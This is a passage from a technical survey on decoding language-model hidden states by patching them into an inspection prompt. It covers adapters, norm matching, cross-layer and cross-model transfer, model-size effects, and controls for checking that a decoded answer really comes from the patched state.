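The table shows the loss on labels held out from training, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The SAE vectors and topic vectors both come from layer 19. The topic vectors come from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas", after subtracting the average state over all topics.

| Adapter | Parameters | Loss on SAE vectors | Loss on topic vectors |
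|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scale, bias and rank-64 map | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Full-rank map | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

The best adapter for SAE vectors reduces the loss by $4.834-1.619=3.215$. A single global scale accounts for 0.291 of this, or 9%. Adding the bias accounts for another 2.756, or about 85%, and the low-rank map accounts for the remaining 5%. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added, and the comparison doesn't include a bias without a learned scale.

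One scale for all vectors therefore corrects little. It raises the typical probability of each label token from about 0.8% to 1.1%, while the scale and bias together raise it to about 17%.

### How much of the bias is label style

The bias is the same for every vector, so it contains no information about any particular one. It can still greatly reduce the loss by making the model write in the style of the training labels. Pepper and colleagues showed this by giving adapters a zero vector, which leaves only the bias. An adapter trained on one set of SAE labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced a description of the composer of *Eugene Onegin*.

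Another experiment varied the scale of the input vector to an adapter trained on SAE labels written entirely in capitals. The hit rate is the percentage of texts written from a feature's description that activate that feature.

| Scale of the input vector | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
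| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The hit rate is highest at intermediate scales. At low scales the bias dominates, and the descriptions have the right style but little specific content, while at high scales the vector dominates and the style disappears. The scale matters from the first layer here, as it does when a vector is added to the placeholder's state.

Topic recall is a better test of content than the loss. Pepper and colleagues compared each generated description with about 50,000 Wikipedia topics and counted how often the right topic was the closest match. Recall was 1.3% without training and 79.4% with a trained scale and bias. A constant bias alone would produce the same description for every topic, so style can't directly explain this gain. With the bias in place, the model must be using the vector to identify the topic.

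But the bias has to suit the task. An adapter of the same form trained on SAE labels reached only 8.7% on the same topic vectors. The evaluation tried six scales for each adapter, so a poor choice of scale probably wasn't the main reason for the low score. The learned bias seems to act like a prompt for a particular kind of description.

The topic recall figures count the best of six descriptions, chosen with knowledge of the right topic. Recall also varies by model. Correcting the scale and adding a bias gave 46.9% in Gemma 2 9B but only 8.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B, where a full-rank map reached 52.6%, so the simpler correction isn't enough for some models.

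For SAE vectors, the practical gain is smaller than the fall in loss suggests. The hit rate rose from 30.1% without training to 46.1% with a scale and bias. Adding a low-rank map reduced the loss further, but the hit rate was slightly lower, at 44.6%. Much of the 85% is therefore probably style, although the bias clearly also helps the model use the vector.

### Why a full-rank map helps in one case and overfits in another

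A full-rank map did best on topic vectors but overfitted on SAE vectors, where its loss fell to 0.64 in training but was 1.743 on new vectors. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, since after one pass through the data its loss on new vectors was 1.691, already higher than the low-rank map's 1.661.

Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of directions the vectors span. More than 90% of the variation in topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions. Within that space, the map has about $200\times4{,}096\approx 819{,}000$ useful parameters, so it has to learn patterns that many topics share. SAE vectors spread across nearly the whole space, so a full-rank map can treat many directions separately and memorise their labels.

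Another possible explanation is the number of labels, since each topic has about 17 and each SAE feature has only one. But when the researchers trained on topics with one label each, the loss on new topics kept falling. When they gave each SAE feature six labels, the map still overfitted partway through the first pass. These results support the explanation based on dimensions.

An adapter that works well on one kind of vector may not work well on another. The full-rank map trained on topics had a hit rate of 22.1% on SAE features, worse than the 30.1% without an adapter. The simpler scale-and-bias adapter trained on the same topics reached 39.3%. On ordinary hidden states, in the search for unstated intermediate names, a topic-trained adapter found the name for 91.0% of the questions. An SAE-trained adapter found it for 66.4% and often described the current token instead.

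An adapter should therefore learn from vectors and labels that resemble those in its intended use. For SAE labels, more data helped less after 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. Training took 4 to 6 hours on one A100 GPU for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a decoder on the same data gave similar results, with topic recall of 81.6% compared with 82.9% for an adapter.

### One adapter for all layers

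Pepper and colleagues also tested whether each source layer needs its own adapter. They trained 32 scale-and-bias adapters, each on SAE vectors from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and one shared adapter on the vectors from all the layers.

| Method | Hit rate | Features with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 70.2% |
| One adapter per layer | 64.7% | 89.2% |
| One shared adapter | 65.7% | 89.4% |

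The hit rates are higher than in the main evaluation because a hit at any of four scales counted, with no second round of scoring. The comparison within the table is fair in that respect. However, the shared adapter was trained on vectors from 32 times as many layers, and the extra data could explain its one-point advantage.

This is further evidence that layers share a coordinate system. A scale and bias can't rotate a vector, so layer 0 must be able to use directions from many source layers more or less as they are. Pepper and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the bias may mainly act as an instruction that works for any layer. Both explanations could be true, since the bias can't supply the content of the description.

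All the vectors had length 1 before they reached the adapter, so the test removed any differences in norm between layers. One adapter may not work equally well for every layer if the hidden states keep their original length.

### Affine maps between layers and models

An affine map, $f(h)=Ah+b$, can also learn from pairs of hidden states, without any text labels. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their version of the tuned lens this way. They ran the same passages through the model, recorded one state per passage at layer $\ell$ and at the last layer $L$, and solved

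$$\min_{A,b}\sum_s\big\lVert A h_s^\ell+b-h_s^L\big\rVert^2$$

Replacing $L$ with another target layer gives a map between any two layers. Least squares is quick to compute, but with 5,120-dimensional states, each output entry needs 5,121 coefficients, and the researchers had 10,000 passages. That is fewer than two examples per coefficient, so a penalty on large weights would probably help. Attention sinks should also be excluded, because their huge entries can dominate the squared error.

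When this kind of map moves late states into early layers, it can discard the information that the user wants to decode. It is trained to predict the early state of the same token, which doesn't yet contain what the later layers will add, so discarding that information can reduce its error. An adapter trained on text labels avoids this because its loss depends on the description.

When a state is patched from one model into another, an affine map can correct differences in vector width and coordinates as well as in norm. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this by patching states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B, using repetition prompts. Precision reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. For both pairs, precision was higher when the two layers were at corresponding depths, and early target layers in the larger model worked best. A state patched into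 an early layer can therefore keep enough information to recover the next token, even with a map fitted to hidden states.

These peaks come from a search over layer pairs within the same model family. Patching from Vicuna 7B into 13B generally gave better entity descriptions than patching within the 7B model. Patching into Pythia 12B didn't help as much, and that model was already worse at the task than Pythia 6.9B.

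A map fitted to paired states can also be a good starting point for further training. Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to describe vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear map for each source layer. Starting from a map that already predicted the larger model's states gave much better results than starting from random values:

| Inserted vector | Random start | Start from paired states | Llama 3.1 8B describing itself |
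|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature (similarity to reference) | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary hidden state (prediction score) | 12.6 | 33.8 | 49.7 |
| Difference between two states (prediction score) | 12.2 | 20.6 | 32.0 |

The good starting map mattered most for ordinary hidden states, which weren't in the fine-tuning data. But even with this map, the 70B model described them less well than the fine-tuned 8B model did.

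### When the norm is right but the patch still fails

Two studies from 2026 show how much can remain wrong after the norm is corrected. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) learned a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia 160M to layer 16 of Pythia 410M. On normalised vectors, the mapped states had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own states, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

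The researchers then inserted the mapped states while Pythia 410M answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions. The mapped vectors had a mean norm of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the model's own states, so they were about 80 times too short. Most of this mismatch came from training on targets scaled to length 1.

| What the larger model received | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
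| No inserted state | 8.84% |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Mapped states, added at a scale of 0.01 | 9.26% |
| Mapped states, replacing 30% of its own | 4.88% |
| Mapped states as replacements, norm uncorrected | 0.25% |
| Mapped states as replacements, norm corrected | 0.76% |
| Random vectors of the right norm | 0.00% |

Correcting the norm recovered only 0.5 of the 8.6 percentage points lost to replacement, leaving a gap of 8.08 points (95% confidence interval 6.57 to 9.68). Reinserting the model's own states had no effect, so the patching code was not at fault. Mapped states from the wrong question scored 0.52% on a slightly smaller set of questions, about as low as mapped states from the right question. The mapped states therefore showed little sign of conveying anything specific to the question.

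A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 14°. If all states share a large common component, a map can also achieve a high cosine by reproducing that component while missing the differences between states.

This test is harsher than ordinary decoding, which replaces one or a few placeholders and leaves the instructions intact. The protocol required both models to receive identical token sequences, which suggests that the states were replaced along the whole prompt. The larger model also answered fewer than 9% of the questions correctly without any intervention, so there was little room to measure degrees of failure. The result still shows that even when a vector is similar to a native state, its effect on the receiving model has to be tested.

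Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, studied the opposite move, putting an early state in a late position. Their Ouro models run the same stack of layers four times for each token. The researchers skipped the first three passes for the current token and put its embedding into the fourth. The median embedding had a norm of 0.76, while the fourth pass normally receives states with norms from 37 to 51. They measured how often the next token matched the model's normal prediction.

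| Input to the fourth pass | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged embedding | 55.2% | 75.1% |
| Embedding after a linear map | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| The model's true state after three passes | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The linear map recovered 60% of the gap in the smaller model and 70% in the larger one, with both models' weights frozen. It changed both length and direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much rescaling alone would have achieved. Part of the remaining gap may be due to information missing from the embedding, which the skipped passes would have added from the context.

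More elaborate frozen adapters reached at most about 95% agreement. After fine-tuning that included late entry, Ouro 2.6B reached 96.2%, measured against the fine-tuned model's own predictions. Fine-tuning can therefore correct mismatches that an input map can't, but the result is a different model from the one that produced the original states.

### Which remedy to use

The choice depends on where the vector comes from and how many vectors there are to decode.

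| Vector | First remedy | Next step if it fails | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state moved within the same layer | None | Change the prompt or placeholder | Nothing extra |
| Hidden state moved to a distant layer | Norm matching | Try scales from a quarter to four times the native norm | Norms at the target layer |
| A few SAE vectors or differences between states | Scale search for each vector | Use a repetition prompt | Dozens of short passes per vector |
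| Thousands of SAE vectors | Scale-and-bias adapter | Add a low-rank map | Tens of thousands of labelled vectors |
| Topic vectors or similar low-dimensional data | Scale-and-bias adapter | Try a full-rank map | Labelled vectors, including a held-out set |
| Hidden state from another model | Affine map, then norm matching | Fine-tune the receiving model | Paired states from the same texts |

The range of scales for hidden states is a reasonable starting point, not a published standard, because most of the detailed evidence on scale comes from SAE vectors. For an adapter, decoding a zero vector is a useful first check because it shows what the bias produces without any input. Similar descriptions of real vectors are then suspect.

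Moving a state to another model is the hardest case and should usually be the last resort. Norm matching can't align the two models' coordinate systems, and paired states are difficult to collect if the models split text into different tokens. If the original model can generate readable text, decoding the state in that model avoids both problems.

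## Do larger models tolerate misplaced states better?

Some of the best results with late states in early layers come from LLaMA 2 70B. This may be because larger models tolerate misplaced states better, meaning that they lose less accuracy when a state comes from a different layer. But larger models may also write better descriptions of any patched state, including one that stays in its own layer, which could produce the same results without greater tolerance.

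Let $A(\ell,\ell^*)$ be the decoding accuracy for states from layer $\ell$ inserted at layer $\ell^*$, and let $c$ be the accuracy when the inserted states belong to the wrong items. The share of same-layer performance that survives the move is

$$R(\ell,\ell^*)=\frac{A(\ell,\ell^*)-c}{A(\ell,\ell)-c}$$

Suppose $c$ is 10%. A small model scores 60% with same-layer patching and 35% across layers, while a large one scores 90% and 50%. The large model scores higher in both conditions, but $R$ is 0.5 for both, so they tolerate misplaced states equally well. Most published comparisons report only one of the two accuracies.

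### Larger models usually give better descriptions

Chen and colleagues ran their TextWorld test, in which the model chooses between two descriptions of an object's condition, on three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. The 7B and 13B models scored lower than the 70B model, but they also gave more responses that were neither of the two options (27.17% for the 7B model and 17.68% for the 13B model, compared with 3.84% for the 70B model). Among the remaining responses, all three models had similar accuracy.

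Differences in how often the models follow the instruction could alone produce a large gap in accuracy. If each model were right in 75% of the answers that followed the instruction, and all other answers counted as wrong, total accuracy would be 55%, 62% and 72%.

The filter may hide some real differences, though, because a badly placed state could itself disrupt the model enough to make it ignore the instruction. The filter would then remove failures that the misplacement caused. Asking the same questions with the object's name typed out would show how often each model breaks the rules without a patch. The insertion point also complicates the comparison, because the default target layer, layer 3, is 9% of the way through the 7B model but only 4% of the way through the 70B model.

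Pepper and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models know more about most topics, so the researchers needed to separate that knowledge from the ability to decode a vector. They asked each model to describe a topic without naming it, as in the party game Taboo, and checked whether the description could be matched to the right topic out of about 50,000. They also had each model describe the topic from its vector, using a trained adapter, and scored those descriptions the same way. The Taboo score is a ceiling, since a model can hardly describe a topic better from a vector than from the topic's name.

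The Taboo score levelled off at an intermediate model size, while the adapter's score kept rising up to 72B, so the gap between them narrowed. The paper plots this trend, but its text doesn't give the change in points. Any improvement in the adapter narrows the gap once the Taboo score is flat, so the narrowing is less informative than the fact that decoding kept improving after the models had stopped getting better at describing the topics.

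That improvement may not come entirely from the language models. The adapter is a full-rank map, so it has more parameters when the vectors are wider, about 13 million for the 7B model and 67 million for the 72B model. The training vectors also came from 14 layers in the smallest model and 40 in the largest, so the largest had almost three times as many vectors available. Without an adapter, scores were too low at every size to show whether size helps.

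SAE vectors are a better test of the untrained method. The table compares the hit rates that Pepper and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The hit rate is how often texts written from a feature's description activate that feature.

| Source of the description | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained decoding | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Scale-and-bias adapter | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| Scale, bias and low-rank map | 55.2% | 69.7% |
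| Existing labels | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Existing labels and five paraphrases | 56.1% | 60.4% |

Untrained decoding scored almost 12 points higher on the larger model. The vectors came from similar relative depths (layer 19 of 32 and layer 50 of 80), and the existing labels scored about the same at both sizes, so the larger model's features don't seem to have been easier to activate. Still, each model wrote the texts that tested its own descriptions, and the two sets of features were different. Despite the higher score, the share of features that untrained decoding activated at least once fell from 69.1% to 61.9%, and the share for paraphrased labels fell from 89.5% to 79.8%.

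Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a counterexample in Pythia, where the 6.9B model described entities better than the 12B model by three measures of similarity to Wikipedia's descriptions. They suggest that the larger model may be biased towards generating output at the expense of processing its input, but they did not test this explanation. They patched each state into the same layer it came from, so the states weren't misplaced. The result covers only the quality of the descriptions, and only for the first ten layers of each model.

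In all these comparisons, the model that produces the states and the model that reads them increase in size together. Patching between models of different sizes can separate the two effects, but the results conflict. Vicuna 13B described the 7B model's states better than the 7B model did, whereas a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B described the 8B model's ordinary hidden states worse than a fine-tuned 8B model did.

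The evidence reasonably supports the claim that larger models tend to give better descriptions. Part of their advantage is that they are better at following instructions, and the Pythia results show that larger models don't always have this advantage.

### Evidence on tolerance

Tests that rearrange a model's layers give indirect evidence about tolerance, because swapping two layers makes the model process states at slightly the wrong stage. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers withstood deletions and swaps better. In their GPT-2 models, size and depth increase together, from 124 million parameters and 12 layers to 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Deleting one layer removes 8% of the layers in the smallest model and 2% in the largest, so the test was also milder for the larger model.

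Size mattered less than other differences between the GPT-2 and Pythia families. GPT-2 was more robust, even though the Pythia models had up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 benefited from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and from having fewer parameters in each layer. Dividing total parameters by layers gives about 31 million for the largest GPT-2 model and 216 million for Pythia 6.9B, so deleting a layer from GPT-2 removes far fewer parameters.

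Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, provides the clearest evidence that model size doesn't determine tolerance. He overwrote one layer's weights with those of a neighbouring layer and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. He treats values below 0.05 as negligible and values of 0.10 or more as a meaningful difference.

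| Model | Parameters | Layers | Neighbouring pairs that could replace each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 22 of 23 below 0.10 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 22 | 16 of 21 below 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 27 of 31 below 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 | None below 0.10 |

Qwen3 8B tolerated replacement the worst, far worse than both smaller models, while the other 8B model tolerated it the best. The test prompts weren't the same for every model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

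When Garcia deleted layers instead, Qwen3 8B degraded less than Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the least harmful set of three layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10.2% in Qwen and 28.3% in Llama. A model can therefore be robust to a missing layer but fragile when a layer does the wrong thing. Neither result directly measures how a model would handle a vector from another prompt at one token position.

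The layout of the layers may give larger models an advantage. Sun and colleagues compared hidden states across Pythia models of different sizes. Even the 70M model had distinct beginning, middle and ending groups of layers, and the ending group was a single layer at every size. Because the 70M model has six layers and the 12B model has 36, a randomly chosen source layer is less likely to fall in the ending group of the larger model. The paper is inconsistent about the beginning group, whose share of the layers shrinks with model size in one passage but stays constant in another.

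Among decoding experiments, the best hint comes from two Qwen models in the study by Pepper and colleagues. They inserted every vector at layer 0, so vectors from later source layers moved farther. At its best single source layer, the 32B model ranked the right topic first for 32.3% of topics, compared with 39.9% for the 14B model. But the 32B model did better when scores were averaged over the middle half of the layers. Its drop from the best layer to this average was therefore at least 7.6 points smaller, which means its scores varied less across source layers.

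Greater tolerance could explain the flatter profile, but so could topic information being spread more evenly across the 32B model's layers. Each adapter also learned from all of these source layers, and the researchers scaled every vector to length 1, so the result provides little evidence about raw hidden states with their original norms.

Other decoding results are mixed or show the opposite. In the back-patching experiments, patches at the end of the inner phrase corrected a larger share of wrong answers in LLaMA 3 70B than in LLaMA 3 8B, but the 70B model had over six times as many layer pairs to try. In LLaMA 2 and Pythia, patches at this position corrected a smaller share in the larger models, even though those models had more pairs. For activation oracles, the choice between the first and second layer mattered only in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B.

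The evidence doesn't yet establish that larger models tolerate misplaced states better. Depth seems to help with small rearrangements of layers, but differences between model families can outweigh its effect. No published study appears to have varied both model size and the distance between source and target layers while comparing each result with same-layer patching. Someone who moves a decoding setup from an 8B model to a 70B model should therefore measure the norms and search for layers again.

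### What could make larger models more tolerant

Five explanations are plausible. They make different predictions, and some would improve descriptions without affecting tolerance.

| Explanation | Where the advantage should appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Better instruction following | Equally in same-layer patching, cross-layer patching and ordinary text | Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers |
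| More layers above the target | Mainly when the task needs further processing | Leaving the same number of layers above the target |
| Smaller change per layer | When the state moves a fixed number of layers | Moving it a fixed fraction of the depth |
| Wider vectors | Between models with equal depth but different widths | Comparing models of equal width |
| Better adapters or labels | Only with a trained adapter | Using no adapter, or equal adapters and labels |

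The test on LLaMA-2-Chat supports instruction following as an explanation for better descriptions. This explanation doesn't predict greater tolerance of misplaced states, because a model that follows instructions better should also produce better descriptions with same-layer patching.

Extra layers could help by giving the model more opportunities to process an unfamiliar state. A state inserted at layer 3 has 29 layers left in a 32-layer model and 77 in an 80-layer model. Results from Qwen 2.5 only partly support this idea. The 32B model, with 64 layers, did better on average than the 48-layer 14B model, but worse when each model used its best layer. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the 32B model's additional layers may mainly refine the output, since its best source layer was only 38% of the way through the model, compared with 63% to 73% for the other models.

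A smaller change per layer would make a move of ten layers less disruptive in a deeper model. Suppose the norm of the hidden states grows fivefold over the whole depth, by the same factor at each layer. Over ten layers, it then grows by a factor of 1.65 in a 32-layer model and 1.22 in an 80-layer model. Over a quarter of the depth, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in both, so the deeper model has no advantage. Real norms don't grow this evenly, but the example shows why a fair comparison needs equal relative depths.

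Wider vectors let features coexist with less interference. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192. A misplaced state that slightly activates the wrong features might therefore disrupt a wider model less. The two middle Qwen models have the same width, 5,120, so width can't explain the difference between them.

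The size of the adapter and the number of vectors could explain the trend across the Qwen models, but the quality of the training labels can't, because all four adapters learned from descriptions of the same topics. An adapter learns to correct the misplacement, so a high score may reflect a good correction instead of a tolerant model.

### An experiment that would decide

A good test would use several sizes of one model family and no trained adapter. Qwen 2.5 is a reasonable choice because it has two models of equal width and different depth. Pythia could be used to compare models of equal depth and different width, since its 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and its 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32.

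The task should require as little writing skill as possible. One option is to ask for a country's currency in a prompt that ends with the placeholder, then compare the probabilities of a fixed list of answers that begin with different tokens. This removes most of the effect of instruction following and keeps the original placeholder from contaminating the answer. The test should include only facts that every model can recall from ordinary text. Pepper and colleagues similarly filtered their topics, keeping the 1,559 that all four Qwen models could describe well.

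1. Take source states at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth, and insert them at the same five depths. This gives five same-layer and 20 cross-layer combinations.
2. Run each cross-layer combination twice, once with the original vector and once with norm matching. With the same-layer runs, there are 45 conditions per model.
3. Repeat all conditions with states from the wrong countries to estimate $c$.
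4. Compute $R$ for every cross-layer condition, and leave out source layers whose same-layer accuracy is close to $c$, because the ratio is unreliable there.
5. Add moves of a fixed number of layers, such as ten, to test whether absolute or relative distance matters.

Each condition needs about 1,000 examples to give a margin of error of 3 percentage points when accuracy is 50%. There are too few countries for that, so the test would need several kinds of facts and several source texts for each. The main grid would then take 45,000 short passes per model, or 90,000 with the wrong-item controls, without generating any text.

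$R$ may be low because the state doesn't suit the target layer, or because that layer is a poor place to insert any state. The same-layer accuracy at the target, $A(\ell^*,\ell^*)$, helps distinguish these causes. If that accuracy is low too, the low $R$ isn't evidence of low tolerance. $R$ can exceed 1 when an earlier target layer gives the model useful extra processing.

If accuracy rises with size but $R$ doesn't, larger models are only better at the task. If $R$ rises for unmatched states but not for norm-matched ones, larger models are better at handling vectors of the wrong length. An increase in both conditions would mean that larger models also cope better with directions from other layers. Comparing the pairs of models with equal width or equal depth could then show whether width or depth is responsible.

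## Checking that a decoding comes from the patched state

A description can be fluent and correct even if the patched state contributed nothing to it. The inspection prompt may suggest the answer, the model may guess a common one, or the user may have tried so many layers that one was likely to produce the right answer by chance. To detect these problems, the user has to compare the decoding with runs where the right state wasn't patched in.

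### A test for one layer pair and scale

1. Write down what counts as a correct answer before looking at any output.
2. Divide the examples into a selection set and a reporting set, with no subject in both.
3. Choose the source layer, target layer, scale and prompt wording on the selection set only.
4. Run the chosen setting on the reporting set with greedy decoding, then run each control on the same examples.
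5. Score every condition by the same rule and report all the scores together.

| Control | What the placeholder receives | What a low score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched inspection prompt | Nothing, so it keeps its own state | The prompt's wording produces the answer |
| Random vector | A random direction with the norm of the inserted state | Any disturbance of this size produces the answer |
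| Unrelated state | A state from another source prompt, at the same layer and kind of token | Any real hidden state produces the answer |
| Same-layer patching | The right state, inserted at its own layer | Nothing, but the score is a reference for the cost of moving the state |

The unrelated state is a stricter control than the random vector. Hidden states from the same layer can share a large component that a random vector lacks, so a random vector may simply disrupt the model's processing. An unrelated state is a typical input for the later layers and differs from the original state mainly in content. If the inspection prompt is the same for every example, this control needs no extra runs, because the user can score the existing outputs against the answers to other examples.

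Same-layer patching can score lower than cross-layer patching at a late layer, either because of placeholder contamination or because few layers remain to process the state, so its score is not an upper limit.

Two further runs use ordinary text instead of a patch. Typing the subject's name into the inspection prompt shows what the model answers from its own knowledge. Giving the model the full source text and the question shows whether the task requires access to hidden states.

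All conditions use the same examples, so the test should be paired. Li and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the examples where two conditions disagree. Suppose 60 examples succeed only with the right state and 12 succeed only with the unrelated state. The statistic is $(60-12)^2/(60+12)=32$, far above the usual 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

The whole run is also worth repeating. When Li and colleagues ran their Patchscopes evaluation on Llama 3.1 8B one job after another instead of in parallel, average accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They attribute the change to non-determinism, but an unnoticed difference between the two set-ups is also possible, because accuracy rose in all six categories and random variation would more often raise some and lower others.

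### Why the best layer needs new examples

If 24 layer pairs all have a true accuracy of 30% and the user tests each one on 50 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 43% on average, despite being no better than the rest. The real excess would be smaller because the pairs share the same examples, but the user can only measure how much of the best score was luck by testing on new examples. The same problem arises when the user picks the best of several scales, prompts or token positions.

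The problem is worse when the user picks a different layer for each example. In the attribute test by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it. With 32 target layers and a 5% chance of a lucky hit at each, independent attempts would succeed with probability

$$1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$$

Real attempts are correlated because they use the same vector, prompt and model, and neighbouring target layers often lead to the same text. If the model outputs "dollar" whenever it fails to decode the state, it may do so at all 32 layers, giving 32 hits for the United States and none for Japan. The chance of a lucky success stays at 5% if the attempts are perfectly correlated, but would be about 34% if the layers behaved like eight independent groups.

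The unrelated-state control can measure the true rate, which no formula gives. The user applies the any-layer rule to states from the wrong subjects and counts how often the right answer still appears.

The number of possible answers matters too. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a model that named a solid, liquid or gas at random at each one would almost always be right at least once. Patching scored 92% on this task, compared with 74% for a linear probe, but the comparison favours patching because the probe made only one prediction per source layer. On company CEOs, patching scored 48% and the probe 5%, but there the probe had a different disadvantage because it could only choose names from its training examples. Few people run two companies, so the correct name was rarely among them.

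Li and colleagues also patched Llama's states using one fixed pair of layers, from layer 15 into the first layer. Average accuracy over the six categories was about 0.12, compared with 0.38 under the any-layer rule. Part of this gap may be due to a poor choice of pair, since they did not select it for accuracy.

Pepper and colleagues' full-rank adapter identified the right topic for 82.9% of held-out topics at one fixed scale, and for 93.7% when the best of six descriptions counted. In their search for unstated intermediate names, they generated ten descriptions for each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, or 6,400 per question. If each description independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the name by accident, about 47% of questions would get at least one accidental hit. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect their comparison between trained and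 untrained decoding, which had equal numbers of attempts.

Their task also has a natural control. In "The author of the novel The Republic", the model cannot infer Plato before it reaches "Republic". Mentions of Plato in descriptions of earlier tokens must therefore be accidental, and their frequency gives a background rate.

One good way to report a search is to publish the full grid, with the accuracy of every layer pair averaged over examples, and a matching grid for unrelated states. Another is to choose one pair on the selection set and report its accuracy on the reporting set. An any-layer score can be added to measure whether the information is recoverable, provided the controls are scored by the same rule.

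### Which words depend on the patch

Once a model has written a few words, it can continue from those words alone. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the patched state may contain the whole statement or only the mountain's name, with the model generating the rest from what it had already written.

Their relevancy score measures how much the patch changes the probability of each generated token:

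$$r_i=P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i},h)-P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the inspection prompt, $t_{<i}$ are the tokens generated so far, and $h$ is the patched state. The second term comes from a run without the patch that receives the same earlier tokens. These invented numbers show how it works:

| Token | Probability with patch | Probability without patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
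| Everest | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| tourist | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| attraction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The last two words get low scores because the model would probably have written them without the patch. But a low score doesn't prove that the state lacked the information. Even if the state identified the mountain perfectly, "Everest" would lose more than half of its possible score because "Mount" already makes it likely.

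A high score shows only that the token depends on the patch. If a state from "United States" makes the model write "New York City", the city's name can score highly even though the layers above the target layer retrieved it from the model's weights. A random vector can also produce high scores, because it changes which tokens the model writes. It therefore helps to compute scores for random vectors, or to replace the formula's unpatched run with one patched with an unrelated state.

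The score also gives equal weight to equal changes in probability, whatever the starting value. A rise from 0.001 to 0.051 counts the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first makes the token 51 times as likely. Also reporting the logarithm of the probability ratio distinguishes these cases.

### The purple broccoli

Gong and colleagues used their purple broccoli and similar items to measure how far a model's expectations can override a patched state. When asked in the inspection prompt whether "x" was green or purple, the model often answered "green". They asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, so a preference for the first option couldn't explain the result.

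One experiment identified each item's two most common colours in a large text collection, then used source texts that always gave the item the second most common colour. It compared items for which the model was strongly biased towards the most common colour with items for which it had no clear bias. In all four models, the correct colour appeared less often for the first group, by 11.84% to 28.47% (18.84% on average). In Llama 3 8B it appeared in only 23% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

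Word frequencies explain part of this preference. In Llama 3.2 1B, a one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap between the two colour words multiplied the odds of a strong preference by about nine. But the frequency gap alone was a weak predictor, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The proposed remedy, BALOR, subtracts this preference. It runs a second, unpatched prompt that names the item, such as "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", and combines the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities):

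$$z_{\text{BALOR}}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{patched}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{named}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For colours, the method raised the share of correct answers from 23% to 56% in Llama 3 8B and from 48% to 73% in Qwen3 4B. In nearly all tests, it also worked better than instructions to use only the information provided.

These results don't show that every corrected answer came from the state. Suppose naming broccoli gives "green" a lead of 2 over "purple", and a patched state with no colour information gives "green" a lead of only 1 because it identifies broccoli less clearly. With $\alpha=2$, the corrected lead is $3\times1-2\times2=-1$, so the method outputs "purple" without any evidence for it. In the main tests, the less expected answer was always correct, so this error would count as a success.

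Pairs of source texts that differ only in the attribute can show whether the answer follows the patched state, since the subject stays the same. A faithful decoding should give "purple" for a purple broccoli, "green" for a green one, and the usual answer when the text mentions no colour. This test is also useful without BALOR.

### Knowledge supplied by the model that reads the state

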